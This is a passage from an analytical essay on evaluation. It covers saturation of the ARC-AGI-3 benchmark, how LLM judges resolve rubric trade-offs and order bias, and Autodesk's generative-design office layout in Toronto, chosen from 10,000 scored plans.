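ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a replacement can wear out. It consists of small games that come without rules or a stated goal, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of them. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more moves than a typical person needs. When the benchmark appeared on March 25, 2026, the best verified score was 0.51%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. ARC Prize lists these later scores:

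| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Scores on the benchmark rose from almost zero to almost perfect in a little over five months. By mid-November the five best scores were within three points of each other.

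However, these scores depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between moves, but 62.7% with the standard harness, which preserves only the notes the model writes. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also required the adapter.

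Scores also differ more with the standard harness than with the adapter. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapter, all six scores fell between 96.7% and 99.9%, but with the standard harness they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. These are settings of a single model, but they suggest that stricter conditions can make a saturated test informative again without any new tasks. Results from the harness closest to the one a buyer will use are probably more useful, since scores from the other may not apply.

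### What each approach costs

New questions can be very cheap to produce. For *FinInteract* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous questions about finance, a model wrote the items from existing passages. Only about one passage in nine yielded a usable item, but running the models still cost only $0.31 per item, or about $54 for all 173. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) describes software that automates the whole process and revises a benchmark according to how well models do on it.

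*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that writing questions the best models can't answer takes people who work near the limits of human ability in a field and who can establish a correct answer even where experts disagree. Cognition's maintainers, for example, spent more than 40 hours on each coding task. Software that automatically revises questions to find hard ones may also collect faulty ones, because good models get those wrong too.

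Testing people and running the models cost money too. ARC Prize tested about 500 people before the launch of ARC-AGI-3 and paid them $115 per 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game completed. If each person came once, the session fees totaled about $57,500, not including the cost of designing the games. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the standard harness cost another $26,098.

Pairwise judging in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* cost between $55 and $105 for each half-year's group of models, not counting producing the transcripts. In coding and cybersecurity, judging a tenth of the tasks, for about $6, was enough to beat the baseline. But the method works only if the abilities of earlier models are known, and the study measured those on harder tasks that not all the models had solved. Pairwise judging can therefore help for perhaps half a year while a new benchmark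 is being written, but it doesn't remove the need for one.

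## Grading rubrics that do not say which answer wins

Most LLM judges receive two answers and a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer, and name the better one. Many rubrics don't say how to weigh the criteria against each other, so they don't determine which answer wins when each is better on a different criterion.

Pan and colleagues illustrate this with the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A mentions walking and the bus, and adds that walking is free. Answer B gives a single short recommendation. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria and permits either of these weightings:

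| Criterion | A | B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it passes. A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under weighting 1, and B wins by the same margin under weighting 2.

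### When a rubric supports a winner

To compare two answers, write +1 for each criterion that only A passes, −1 for each that only B passes, and 0 where they are equal. Multiply each number by the criterion's weight and add up the results. This gives the weighted difference, which is A's score minus B's. The admissible weights are all the weightings that the rubric permits, and each may give a different result, so Pan and colleagues compute the smallest and the largest weighted difference:

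smallest = min (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d)

largest = max (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d)

Here the x's are the differences on the d criteria, and the minimum and maximum are taken over all admissible weights. The rubric supports A only if the minimum is above zero, and B only if the maximum is below zero.

In the campus example, the differences are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Weighting 1 gives 0.35 + 0.35 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.40, and weighting 2 gives −0.40. Every mixture of the two weightings is also admissible, so the interval runs from −0.40 to 0.40 and the rubric supports neither answer. Equal weights, which are halfway between the two weightings, give a tie.

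Now suppose the rubric's owner requires the first two criteria to carry at least 60% of the weight. The smallest difference becomes 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so the interval runs from 0.20 to 0.40 and A wins. As with the value of daylight in the first section, the owner only needs to know a range.

Narrowing the admissible weights can settle an undecided pair, but it never reverses a winner that the rubric already supported. If the only requirement is that every criterion has some positive weight, the rule supports a winner only when one answer dominates the other. The weights must have a positive minimum, because if a weight could be zero, an answer that was better on that criterion alone would have an interval starting at zero, and the rule would not pick a winner.

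### Winners without a stated reason

A judge that names a winner in the campus example has added a trade-off of its own. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" when the judge doesn't state the trade-off. The term describes only the judge's output, not how the model reached it. The verdict may well be sensible, but a reader can't tell which part came from the rubric and which from the judge, so they can't object to the judge's part.

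Grading software often adds a trade-off too. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), rubric-based judges typically give every criterion the same weight. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France loses to a wrong one that has a heading and a friendly closing. Anyone who reads the code can find the equal weights, but a judge that compares two answers as a whole leaves no record of how it weighed the criteria, even if its prompt contains a scoring scheme. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found that many widely used LLM judges do not apply such schemes faithfully.

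### Conflicts with a known right response

Pan and colleagues built the TradeoffBench benchmark to test how judges handle conflicts between criteria. Software generates simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers, and answers that pass or fail each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. For "Which number is larger: 66 or 11?", one answer includes both required supporting facts but exceeds the word limit, while the other stays within the limit but leaves out a fact.

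In the main test, Pan and colleagues gave the judges only a list of five entries, not the answers themselves. Each entry stated that only A passed, only B passed, or the two were equal. The judges were told to name a winner if one answer dominated, to report equality if all five entries were equal, and to reply "underdetermined" if some entries favored A and others favored B. They were not allowed to use weights, priorities or majority votes. Six open-weight models, running without a reasoning step, correctly answered all 2,566 cases of dominance and all 289 cases of equality. On the 1,345 conflicts, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. The researchers then swapped A and B and ran the test again.

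| Model | Conflicts where it named a winner | Chose the same answer in both orders | Chose the first answer shown in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (9%) | 0 | 0 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10%) | 102 | 0 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (18%) | 62 | 11 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22%) | 165 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (26%) | 72 | 78 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81%) | 176 | 766 |

In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer in both orders, it chose the one that won on more criteria. The models were following the majority rule that the prompt had forbidden, which gives all criteria equal weight. The lists didn't name the criteria, so an answer that won four to one may have been the one with the wrong number.

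Only about a quarter of the 2,233 winners named in the original order were named again when the answers were swapped. GLM-4-9B chose whichever answer came first on 766 conflicts, and Mistral named a winner only when the answer that won on more criteria also came first. When each answer won on the same number of criteria, two of the models never named a winner and the other four always chose the first answer when they named one, so no choice stayed the same after the swap.

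This test shows that the models broke a stated rule. It is weaker evidence of silent value completion, because the prompt included a rule for conflicts and allowed only a verdict, so the judges could not state a trade-off.

### Which answer came first

The order of the options also affects verdicts when judges read ordinary text. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four LLM judges compare AI-written summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, showing each pair in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the summaries reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, the verdict stayed the same after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons on average.

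Judges favored the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout that Zarei and colleagues tested. With the article above the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. With the article below them, it chose the second for 26% and the first for 7%. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't distinguish the summaries by quality. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The pairs with reversed verdicts were barely more alike in wording and content than the others, and two similar texts can still differ in quality.

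Showing the answers in both orders and discarding any verdict that changes is a sensible precaution. But it can't detect silent value completion, because all 577 majority choices in TradeoffBench would have passed this check.

### Judges that reason first

Models that reason before answering almost never broke the rule on bare lists. Pan and colleagues tested three of them on all 243 possible lists of five entries, 180 of which are conflicts. Two orders, three formats and three random seeds brought the total to 9,720 judgments on conflicts. The models named a winner in only two of these, once after overlooking an entry and once after acknowledging a four-to-one conflict but choosing the majority's answer anyway. With reasoning switched off, the same models named a winner in 2,075 judgments, or 21%.

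GPT-6.1-sol, a commercial reasoning model from OpenAI, also judged the full text of the answers. It saw each of 200 conflicts in both orders and never named a winner when the prompt included the explicit rule. Pan and colleagues then removed the rule and asked the model to compare the answers on each criterion and give an overall assessment, still allowing the verdict "underdetermined". The model's own comparisons showed a conflict in all 400 judgments, but it named a winner in 176 of them. In 119, or 29.8% of the 400, it stated no trade-off.

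GPT-6.1-sol also favored the answer that won on more criteria, and chose it every time it named a winner in an uneven split. It named a winner in 5% of the conflicts where each answer won on one criterion, 66% of those that split two to one, and 96% of those that split four to one. A judge might reasonably count criteria when it has nothing else to go on, but readers need to know that it decided this way.

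The 29.8% probably depends a good deal on the prompt, which allowed an explanation but didn't ask for one. In 52 of the 119 cases, the model wrote only the comparisons and the verdict. It stated a trade-off more often on answers from MultiPref, a dataset in which people compare AI-written answers to open-ended requests, doing so in 29 of the 36 cases where it named a winner despite a conflict. Asking the model to state the trade-off might therefore remove much of the problem.

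Such a request won't help if the judge doesn't detect the conflict. Pan and colleagues selected 23 MultiPref pairs on which four people all saw the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. Each of these verdicts followed correctly from the model's own scores, but the models had scored the criteria differently from the people.

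### A three-part audit

For this reason, Pan and colleagues propose checking three things separately:

- Specification support: every admissible weighting gives the same winner.
- Explicit completion: if the rubric supports no winner and someone needs one, they declare a further limit on the weights and record which decisions depend on it.
- Target agreement: the decisions match the overall judgment of the person they are meant to serve.

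In the campus example, the specification supports neither answer, and the 60% minimum is an explicit completion. Only the person who asked can tell whether A was more useful.

A verdict can have full support and still be wrong for a particular person. In each MultiPref comparison, four human raters score two answers on the three criteria and give an overall preference. Pan and colleagues applied the dominance rule to each rater's own scores, then to the average of the other three raters' scores, and compared both results with that rater's overall preference. On the 2,707 comparisons where both versions produced a winner and the rater had a preference, the winner differed from that preference in 16 cases (0.6%) using the rater's own scores and in 780 (28.8%) using the average. Averaging wasn't the cause, because using a single other rater's scores gave 29.9% disagreement on a slightly smaller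 set.

The 0.6% probably makes the dominance rule look better than it is, since people who have just scored an answer higher on every criterion are unlikely to prefer the other one. But the 28.8% is a serious problem for LLM judges, because a judge's scores are never the user's own. In another test, Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol score only the criteria and used software to apply the dominance rule. The resulting winner contradicted a human rater's choice in 56 of 153 cases, compared with 55 of 153 when the model gave the verdict itself. Applying the rule in software guarantees that the verdict follows from the scores, but it didn't bring the verdicts closer to what people preferred.

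### Adding a declared trade-off

To measure what a declared trade-off adds, Pan and colleagues used HUMAINE, a dataset described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). Participants in the US and UK chatted with two anonymous models side by side for at least three turns. They then compared the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and safety, and named an overall winner or a tie.

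Dominance alone decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Pan and colleagues then required each of the four criteria to have a weight between 0.20 and 0.40. Suppose three criteria favor model A and one favors B. A does worst when B's criterion has a weight of 0.40, and it still wins by 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. If two criteria favor A, one favors B and one is tied, A's worst case is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, so the pair stays undecided.

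This trade-off settled another 756 comparisons, which raised the share decided to 80.5%. Where the participant had a preference, the new decisions disagreed with it in 3.9% of cases, compared with 0.9% for dominance. Disagreement across all decisions was still only about 1%, so the overall figure doesn't show that the added decisions were about four times as likely to disagree with the participant.

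### What deferral costs

A judge that picks no winner avoids picking the wrong one, but someone still has to choose. In HUMAINE, the dominance rule gave no winner in 16% of the comparisons where the participant had a clear preference (4,406 of 26,843).

A simple majority of the criteria would have settled many of these. Pan and colleagues tested this rule, which decided 87.8% of all cases, and 1.9% of its decisions went against a clear preference. Subtracting the cases that dominance already settles leaves 2,725 conflicts in which the participant had a preference. The majority rule, which the judges in TradeoffBench followed against instructions, went against that preference in 291 of them, or about 11%. This result on this dataset is a strong argument against deferring in every conflict, at least when mistakes do little harm. It doesn't justify keeping the rule secret, since a developer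 can state it in one sentence.

Pan and colleagues had set a limit of 2.5% on disagreement and used earlier data to choose among the rules. They rejected the majority rule because their upper estimate of its disagreement was 2.58%. With another standard correction for testing several rules at once, it would have passed and become the preferred rule. So the choice between a cautious rule and a bold one can depend on a statistical detail few users would notice.

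Deferral is more useful for deciding what people should review. The conflicts in which three criteria split two to one and the fourth tied made up 8.3% of the majority rule's decisions but contained 54% of its disagreements with clear preferences. A statistical model trained on earlier disagreements found about as many of these disagreements for the same amount of review, but the two-to-one rule needs no training data.

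Judges may also call ties too readily. Zarei and colleagues let their judges call two summaries equal. By itself, this option made verdicts less consistent between the two orders in which the summaries were shown in six of eight settings. The option helped when the judges also assessed each criterion separately and wrote an analysis first, and the two measures together cut inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65%. But the judges then called the summaries equal in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons, and consistently named a winner in only 9% to 29%. No people rated these summaries, so it is unclear how many were equally good. Someone who needs to pick one of twenty summaries would get little help from such a judge.

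### Who sets the weights?

Anyone who can set the weights after reading the answers can decide the winner. In the campus example, they need only pick weighting 1 or weighting 2. Pan and colleagues leave the weights to "stakeholders" and acknowledge that the admissible weights aren't legitimate just because they all give the same verdict. Their audit can show that a decision depended on someone's trade-off, but not whether that person was entitled to make it.

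A language model can set the weights. In the method of Yang and colleagues, a model compares the criteria two at a time, and the method computes weights from the preferences that stay the same when the order of the two criteria is swapped. On six benchmarks, the resulting scores agreed with the preferred answer 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than scores with equal weights. The gain is modest and may be somewhat inflated, since Yang and colleagues chose two of the method's settings separately for each benchmark. The weights are on record and don't depend on the candidate answers. However, they do depend on a model's judgment of what matters, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may lack the knowledge to judge this in fields such as healthcare.

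Another option is to infer the weights from a person's earlier choices. Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 MultiPref raters, using up to four past conflicts for each. For 78 of them, some set of weights fitted all the choices. The method settled 110 new comparisons, but 15% of these decisions went against the rater's clear preference. Using up to eight past conflicts didn't help. No set of weights then fitted four raters' choices, and the method settled only 98 new comparisons. Some people may not use fixed weights. A person who rejects any untruthful answer, however helpful, is applying a veto, which Pan and colleagues say needs a separate rule.

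Users' overall preferences are also an imperfect guide to how much a criterion should count. Pan and colleagues tried a second set of weights for HUMAINE, in which trust and safety could count for up to 0.55. A model that won on the other three criteria could then lose by 0.10 in the worst case, so 238 conflicts in which trust and safety alone opposed the majority stayed undecided. Their totals imply that 225 of these participants had a clear overall preference, and that only 14 of the 225 preferred the model they had rated higher on trust and safety. Someone who chose weights only to match users' preferences would drop the extra protection for trust and safety. A developer might still want it, because a user can't easily tell from a short chat whether a model's advice is safe.

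Users also disagree. Petrova and colleagues found that Mistral's magistral-medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth. The groups may weigh the criteria differently or score the same answers differently, and the rankings don't show which. Either way, a single set of weights is likely to suit some groups better than others.

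*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 77 everyday requests with many acceptable results, such as finding a bag under $75 for a full day of backpacking. For each request, at least three curators agree on the criteria, the parts of the result to be scored and the weight of each part before the graded runs begin. A result passes if its weighted score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3 out of 5. The minimum is a limited veto, so an excellent price comparison can't make up for a missing recommendation. This seems to be the most defensible of these arrangements, although the curators are still guessing what users want. The benchmark also only has to determine whether a bag is acceptable, not which of two acceptable bags to buy.

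Sometimes the rubric lacks a criterion, and no choice of weights will fix that. *EVALAGENT* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for an academic talk on coffee and research productivity. The request doesn't mention a compelling opening or a clear takeaway, though a good talk needs both. The paper's system searches the web for expert advice and turns it into further criteria. The campus question has a similar gap, since the rubric ignores how far away the person lives. If they live ten minutes' walk from campus, that would probably settle the question without anyone having to decide how much weight to give brevity.

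## An office layout chosen from thousands of generated plans

In September 2017 Autodesk, which makes design software, opened an office for more than 250 people in Toronto's MaRS innovation district. According to Autodesk (2017), the office's two main floors were the first large office layout to come from generative design. In this method, designers set the rules for generating many plans and the measures for scoring them. Software then searches for plans with good scores, and people choose among the results.

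The Living, a New York architecture studio that Autodesk bought in 2014, ran the project. Its software scored 10,000 layouts on six measures but had no rule for combining the scores into one.

### How the search worked

*Project Discover* (Nagy, Lau and colleagues, 2017) describes a search through 10,000 office layouts. The building already existed, so its outline could not change. Before the search, the designers decided to divide the floors into 15 "neighborhoods", each for one department or team, with shared rooms between them, so all 10,000 layouts are variations on that one idea.

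The software starts with a point for each neighborhood on a line through the floor. One number moves the point along the line, and a second moves it away from the line. The software then draws boundaries halfway between neighboring points. A third number selects which side of the neighborhood gets the shared rooms. These three numbers per neighborhood, 45 in all, determine the whole plan, because fixed procedures then place the meeting rooms, assign teams to neighborhoods and give people desks in the order of a list. Nagy and colleagues regard the desk assignment as a limitation because the search could not directly control who sat where.

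The search used a genetic algorithm, which began by scoring 100 random layouts. It made most of the next 100 by mixing the numbers of two high-scoring layouts, and occasionally changed a number slightly at random. It could also keep a strong layout unchanged. After 100 rounds, which took five days on one laptop, it had scored 10,000 layouts. This was a tiny fraction of the possible layouts, since there would be about 35 trillion even if each of the 45 numbers had only two possible values. Nagy and colleagues note that the search won't necessarily find the best layout.

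The algorithm needs no weights because it compares layouts by dominance. (Nagy and colleagues loosely describe a dominant design as one that is better on one or more measures, but by that definition, two layouts that each beat the other on some measure would dominate each other.) Dominance still leaves many layouts to choose from, since about 900 of 10,000 random layouts with six independent measures would be undominated.

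### What the six measures counted

| Measure | What the software calculated |
|---|---|
| Adjacency | How far people walk to the colleagues and amenities they want nearby |
| Work style | How far the light, activity and views in an area are from what its team prefers |
| Buzz | How much busy space there is and how widely it is spread |
| Productivity | How much visual and noise distraction each desk gets |
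| Daylight | How much natural light enters over the year |
| Views | What share of desks have a clear view to the outside |

Villaggi, Stoddart and colleagues (2018), in *Survey-Based Simulation of User Satisfaction for Generative Design in Architecture*, give formulas for the first two. Leaving out the extra weight for more important destinations, the first is:

adjacency score = 10 × [sum of *d* × (1 + *f* × *v*)] / *n*

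Here *d* is the shortest walk to a preferred destination, *f* is the number of floors up or down, *v* is a penalty for changing floors, and *n* is the number of walks. Suppose a team's preferred destinations are 20 and 30 meters away on its own floor and 40 meters away on the next. If *v* is 0.5, the 40-meter walk counts as 60 meters. The average is 36.7 meters, which gives a score of 367. Lower scores are better.

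The work style score is a weighted average of the gaps between what a team wants and what it gets, again multiplied by 10, with weights taken from the survey. If the gaps are 0.1 for daylight, 0.5 for activity and 0.3 for views, equal weights give a score of 3.0. A team that cares three times as much about daylight as about either of the others gets 2.2. This is a trade-off rule.

Because the adjacency score is an average, it can hide long walks for some of the staff. A layout where everyone walks 30 meters scores the same as one where half the staff walk 10 meters and the other half walk 50. Nagy and colleagues list fairness among the goals that are hard or impossible to quantify, but this part of it would have been easy to measure, for instance by recording the longest walk.

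Some of the measures also conflict. The software predicts walking routes and counts how many pass through each spot. More busy spots can improve the buzz score, but they lower the productivity score of nearby desks.

The preferences came from a three-stage survey. Focus groups helped set the goals, and then all 270 employees received an anonymous questionnaire, which 70% answered. A second questionnaire, sent only to team leaders and people without a team, supplied the data for the scores. Villaggi and colleagues chose team-level answers partly so that the office could cope with growth and reorganization. That is sensible, but it meant that someone who disagreed with their team leader about noise had little influence on the scores. The project description in Builder's *Autodesk MaRS Office* doesn't quite match this, because it credits the design with considering each employee's welfare.

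### Who chose the layout?

*Project Discover* doesn't name the people who made the final choice or give their reasons. Nagy and colleagues write only that a designer can analyze a set of interesting layouts, discuss them with stakeholders and develop one further. They add that qualities such as beauty can be considered only after the search.

According to Builder, The Living took ten designs to Autodesk's stakeholders, and the team chose one as a baseline, then altered it after late feedback from employees. VICE's *What It's Like Inside an Office Space Designed by AI* reports that the Autodesk executives in charge of the project closely examined the designs. Gordon Kurtenbach, then Autodesk's head of research, told BrainStation about a meeting at which the team presented eight "families" of designs, which at first looked like eight single designs. The Refinery Primer, a guide to Autodesk's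 later software, gives a simpler account in which the designers identified the layout that best met the goals overall.

Most likely, the designers cut the 10,000 layouts to about ten and then chose one with Autodesk's managers. The designers later stated in MCHAP's *Re-Usable Design Workflow* (2023) that they worked with stakeholders and made trade-offs based on "beliefs and qualitative factors". None of these accounts explains why the chosen layout beat the other finalists. An employee with a dark desk therefore can't find out whether the team gave up daylight there for shorter walks or for something that nobody measured. Because the team changed the layout after choosing it, the scores from the search may not describe the office that Autodesk built.

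### How well does the office work?

On its page about the office, Autodesk calls it a high-performing workplace that would have been impossible without generative design, but gives no measurements. Azam Khan, a research director at the company, gave a reason for the claim of impossibility in GfxSpeak's *After designing Autodesk Toronto office, Project Discover goes to design AU 2017*. He thought conventional methods would have made it too complicated and expensive to use detailed input from 250 people. He may be right about the design process, but that doesn't show that the office is good.

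Ramtin Attar, Autodesk's head of design and social impact, said in Chevin's interview that the team could not include cost because it lacked the information, and that the method saved little design time because the software took so long to develop and test.

Attar also showed VICE's reporter a fern that screened one employee's window and desks with a wood finish that staff had preferred to white. These details suggest that Autodesk listened to its employees, but they are not evidence that the search helped, because the 45 numbers did not include plant positions or desk finishes. Robert Woodbury, a professor of interactive arts and technology, told VICE that he did not expect generative design by itself to affect employees' well-being.

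Villaggi and colleagues planned to study the finished office with sensors and surveys. The architecture blog BIM Chapters (2018) mentions a podcast in which John Locke, the project architect, discussed evaluation before and after the move. However, no results seem to have been published. Autodesk's *Hands-on with Project Rediscover*, which explains how the company rebuilt the workflow in newer software, still presents such monitoring as something that can improve the scores.

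Even if a survey found that employees were content, it would not show that the team picked the right layout, because nobody has worked in the other nine. Comparing the office with the previous one would not isolate the effect of the layout, because the building and furniture also changed. It would be more useful to check the predictions one by one, for instance whether people at the desks with the worst productivity scores complain most about distraction.

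### Too many plans and too few measures

The architecture researcher Daniel Davis (2020) disagreed with Autodesk's campaign for generative design, arguing that comparing plans properly is hard work. He asked whether a professor would rather grade 100 essays or write one. A designer would bring a boss three to five ideas, so Davis saw hundreds of options as a sign of bad software. Worse, designers who use measures to narrow the options tend to optimize what is easy to calculate, which was walking time between rooms in the 1960s and 1970s and has more recently been sunlight and views.

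Peter Bentley, a computer scientist and visiting professor at Autodesk, made similar criticisms in *Six Generative Design Pitfalls to Avoid* (2023), published on Autodesk's research site. Bentley once offered an artist software that would evolve shapes for blood cells. The artist decided to make the cells out of clay after learning that the software would require looking through hundreds or thousands of options. Bentley also warns researchers to look at the designs as well as the scores, because the best-scoring design quite often exploits a loophole in the measure.

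David Benjamin, who founded The Living, agrees with part of this. In Architect Magazine's *The Polymath*, he was suspicious of anyone who trusts a result because a computer produced it from data, and said that a computer can't identify a single best design when there are several objectives. The stakeholders in Toronto saw ten layouts rather than 10,000, with the scores of each. Benjamin thinks this leads to a better debate about trade-offs than vague claims that one design is stronger. Marcelo Bernal replied to Davis's article that he had seen designers who were overwhelmed by 2,000 variations at first but came to love the tools for analyzing them.

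This is a good answer to the complaint about the number of plans, since nobody in Toronto had to compare thousands of them. But it makes the first cut, from 10,000 to ten, more important. *Project Discover* suggests grouping layouts with similar input numbers and picking examples from different points along the trade-offs. Both methods are reasonable, but neither can select a layout for a quality that isn't among the six measures. Davis's complaint about measures therefore still applies, and the missing cost figures are a clear example.

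Davis conceded in a 2023 epilogue that some of the article had dated. One of its objections was that no other creative field worked this way, but image generators now offer several pictures for each request, and coding agents can offer several programs. Davis also withdrew the prediction that generative design was doomed, but pointed out that the successful tools show people one answer or a handful.

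### What people pick from pictures and from numbers

Davis and Bentley both appeal to the "paradox of choice", the idea that people choose worse, or less happily, when they have more options. The evidence for it is mixed. In a 2000 experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found that about 30% of shoppers who stopped at a display of 6 jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24. But when Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 50 experiments in 2010, the average effect was close to zero, though it varied widely between studies. A later analysis by Alexander Chernev and colleagues found that the effect is more likely when the options are hard to compare and people are unsure what they want. Both are probably true of choosing among floor plans.

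Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, directly tested how people choose among AI-generated designs. They gave 156 university students, 29 of them drone hobbyists, three tasks such as choosing a drone to monitor wildfires. The tasks had 2, 8 and 16 options. The students saw each set as 3D pictures, as performance figures with a chart, and as both together. Xu and colleagues counted a choice as correct if it was the design that scored best in their own calculation, which weighted hover time, maximum lift, carrying capacity and cost equally.

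The paper's statistics for the task with two options imply that 11% of the students chose the better drone when they saw only pictures, 97% when they saw only numbers, and 65% when they saw both. The better drone looked odd, and about a third of those who had picked it from the numbers dropped it once they also saw the picture. Students also did best with numbers alone when they had 8 or 16 options. Many students preferred symmetrical drones with all the propellers on one level.

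The students may not have been wrong. Xu and colleagues had asked them to use their engineering knowledge and consider real conditions, and a picture may show that a drone would be hard to repair, which the simulator doesn't model. One student wrote of the drone with the best figures, "I don't think it would actually work in real life". In the task with two options, another student observed that the odd drone was better on every measure, so the picture changed a choice that could have been made from the figures alone. With more options, some of the "errors" may come from students who didn't weigh the four criteria equally.

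The study is weaker evidence of choice overload. With 16 options, 66 students, or about 42%, chose the top-scoring drone from the numbers, far fewer than with two. But the task also changed with the number of options, and guessing alone would find the top scorer 50% of the time with two options and 6% with 16. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that varying the number of options was not a main part of the experiment, but they still recommend showing fewer designs at a time and letting users see the numbers before the pictures. The second recommendation has better support, at least where the numbers cover what matters.

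### Floor-plan generators in 2026

In 2020 Davis complained that designers had to build their own generator for each project, since there was no general model for buildings. Researchers have begun to train language models to write floor plans, which weakens this objection, but they still need a way to compare the plans that pass every formal check.

*FLOORA* (2026) presents a model that lays out the interior of a given building shape. A plan succeeds only if it passes every automatic check. For further comparison, a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compares images of two layouts for the same building on architectural quality, validity and usability. It judges each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. On 10,000 pairs, its verdicts agreed with the preferences implied by architects' feedback 77.5% of the time. That is useful for comparing models over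 thousands of plans, but a client choosing between two plans would want a more reliable judgment, and one that considers who will live there, which the images don't show.

*Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also trains a model on automatic checks, then asks volunteers whether its plans look as realistic as real ones. The instructions include a warning that doors appear in fairly arbitrary places even in the real plans. The volunteers therefore judged whether a plan looks plausible, not whether it suits anyone. In *Development and applications of Generative AI in architectural design studios* (2026), students found such tools helpful for visualizing ideas but doubted the accuracy of some results and were reluctant to let AI replace human judgment.

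### Finding out on site

A team can learn what its measures leave out through qualitative research on site. This usually begins with visits to the place where people will use the design or, if that place doesn't exist yet, the place they use now. Researchers walk through it at different times of day with a floor plan and note what the plan doesn't show, such as a door that people prop open or a corridor where they stop to talk. They also watch a single spot for a fixed period and record who uses it, what they use it for, and when it is empty.

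Interviews help explain what the observers saw. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher covers the same topics with everyone but can follow up on their answers. Questions about particular events, such as "Where did you take your last private call?", work better than general ones, such as "Do you have enough privacy?" Participants can also choose what to show the researcher. Marasse (2019) studied an organization's move to an open-plan office partly through photographs, and the employees led that part of the research.

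A post-occupancy evaluation repeats some of this after people have moved in. It comes too late to choose that building's layout, but it can help with the next one. BuildingGreen's *Post-Occupancy Evaluation* describes how the architecture firm Gensler, while designing a large office, went back to a smaller one it had finished for the same client. Staff rarely used the partly enclosed corners meant for teamwork because sound carried too easily, and they disliked the noise and clutter of the copy machines. Gensler changed the new design considerably and added more closed spaces. If several of ten candidate layouts relied on partly enclosed corners, a finding like this would count against them, however good their daylight scores were.

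The Toronto team made a check of this kind before the move, and Villaggi and colleagues published the method. The team modeled the company's old office, scored it on the six measures, and asked several volunteers who worked there to score it from their own experience. Five measures roughly matched. The scores for the sixth, distraction, differed widely because the software had ignored the effect of seeing people walk past and gather in crowded spots. The team added this effect, and all six then matched. The check took little effort and came early enough to affect the search. But the team retested the corrected measure on the same office, so the second match is weak evidence of how well it would work in a new one.

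The Living later compared a prediction with how people used a finished space, though in an exhibit hall rather than the Toronto office. *Design Loop* (Villaggi, Stoddart and colleagues, 2020) describes the hall, whose layout for 7,000 visitors came from a similar search. Before the event, stakeholders estimated how popular each area would be, giving most of the main pavilions a weight of 1.0 and sponsors' booths 0.5. Sixteen cameras then recorded where people went. Adjusting the weights to fit the recordings halved the mismatch between predicted and observed crowds.

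The model still couldn't reproduce the scattered activity near the entrance, because it assumed that everyone was walking from one place to another, while some people were lingering. Someone would have to ask them why, since the cameras can't show their reasons. The adjustment also cut the weight of the food and drink stations by 89%, but the cameras hadn't covered that area, so the researchers attributed the drop to overfitting.

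### Records that others can dispute

A field note is easier to challenge if it separates what the researcher saw from how they interpreted it. A skeptic who reads "Tuesday, 10 to 11, nobody used the corner room and two people took calls on the stairs" can come back on Thursday and see whether the same thing happens, which they can't do with "Staff dislike the corner room." The notes should also include visits that turned up nothing and interviewees' exact words. If the team will use the findings to choose between layouts, it should write down which layout each finding counts against, so that anyone who disagrees can challenge that inference.

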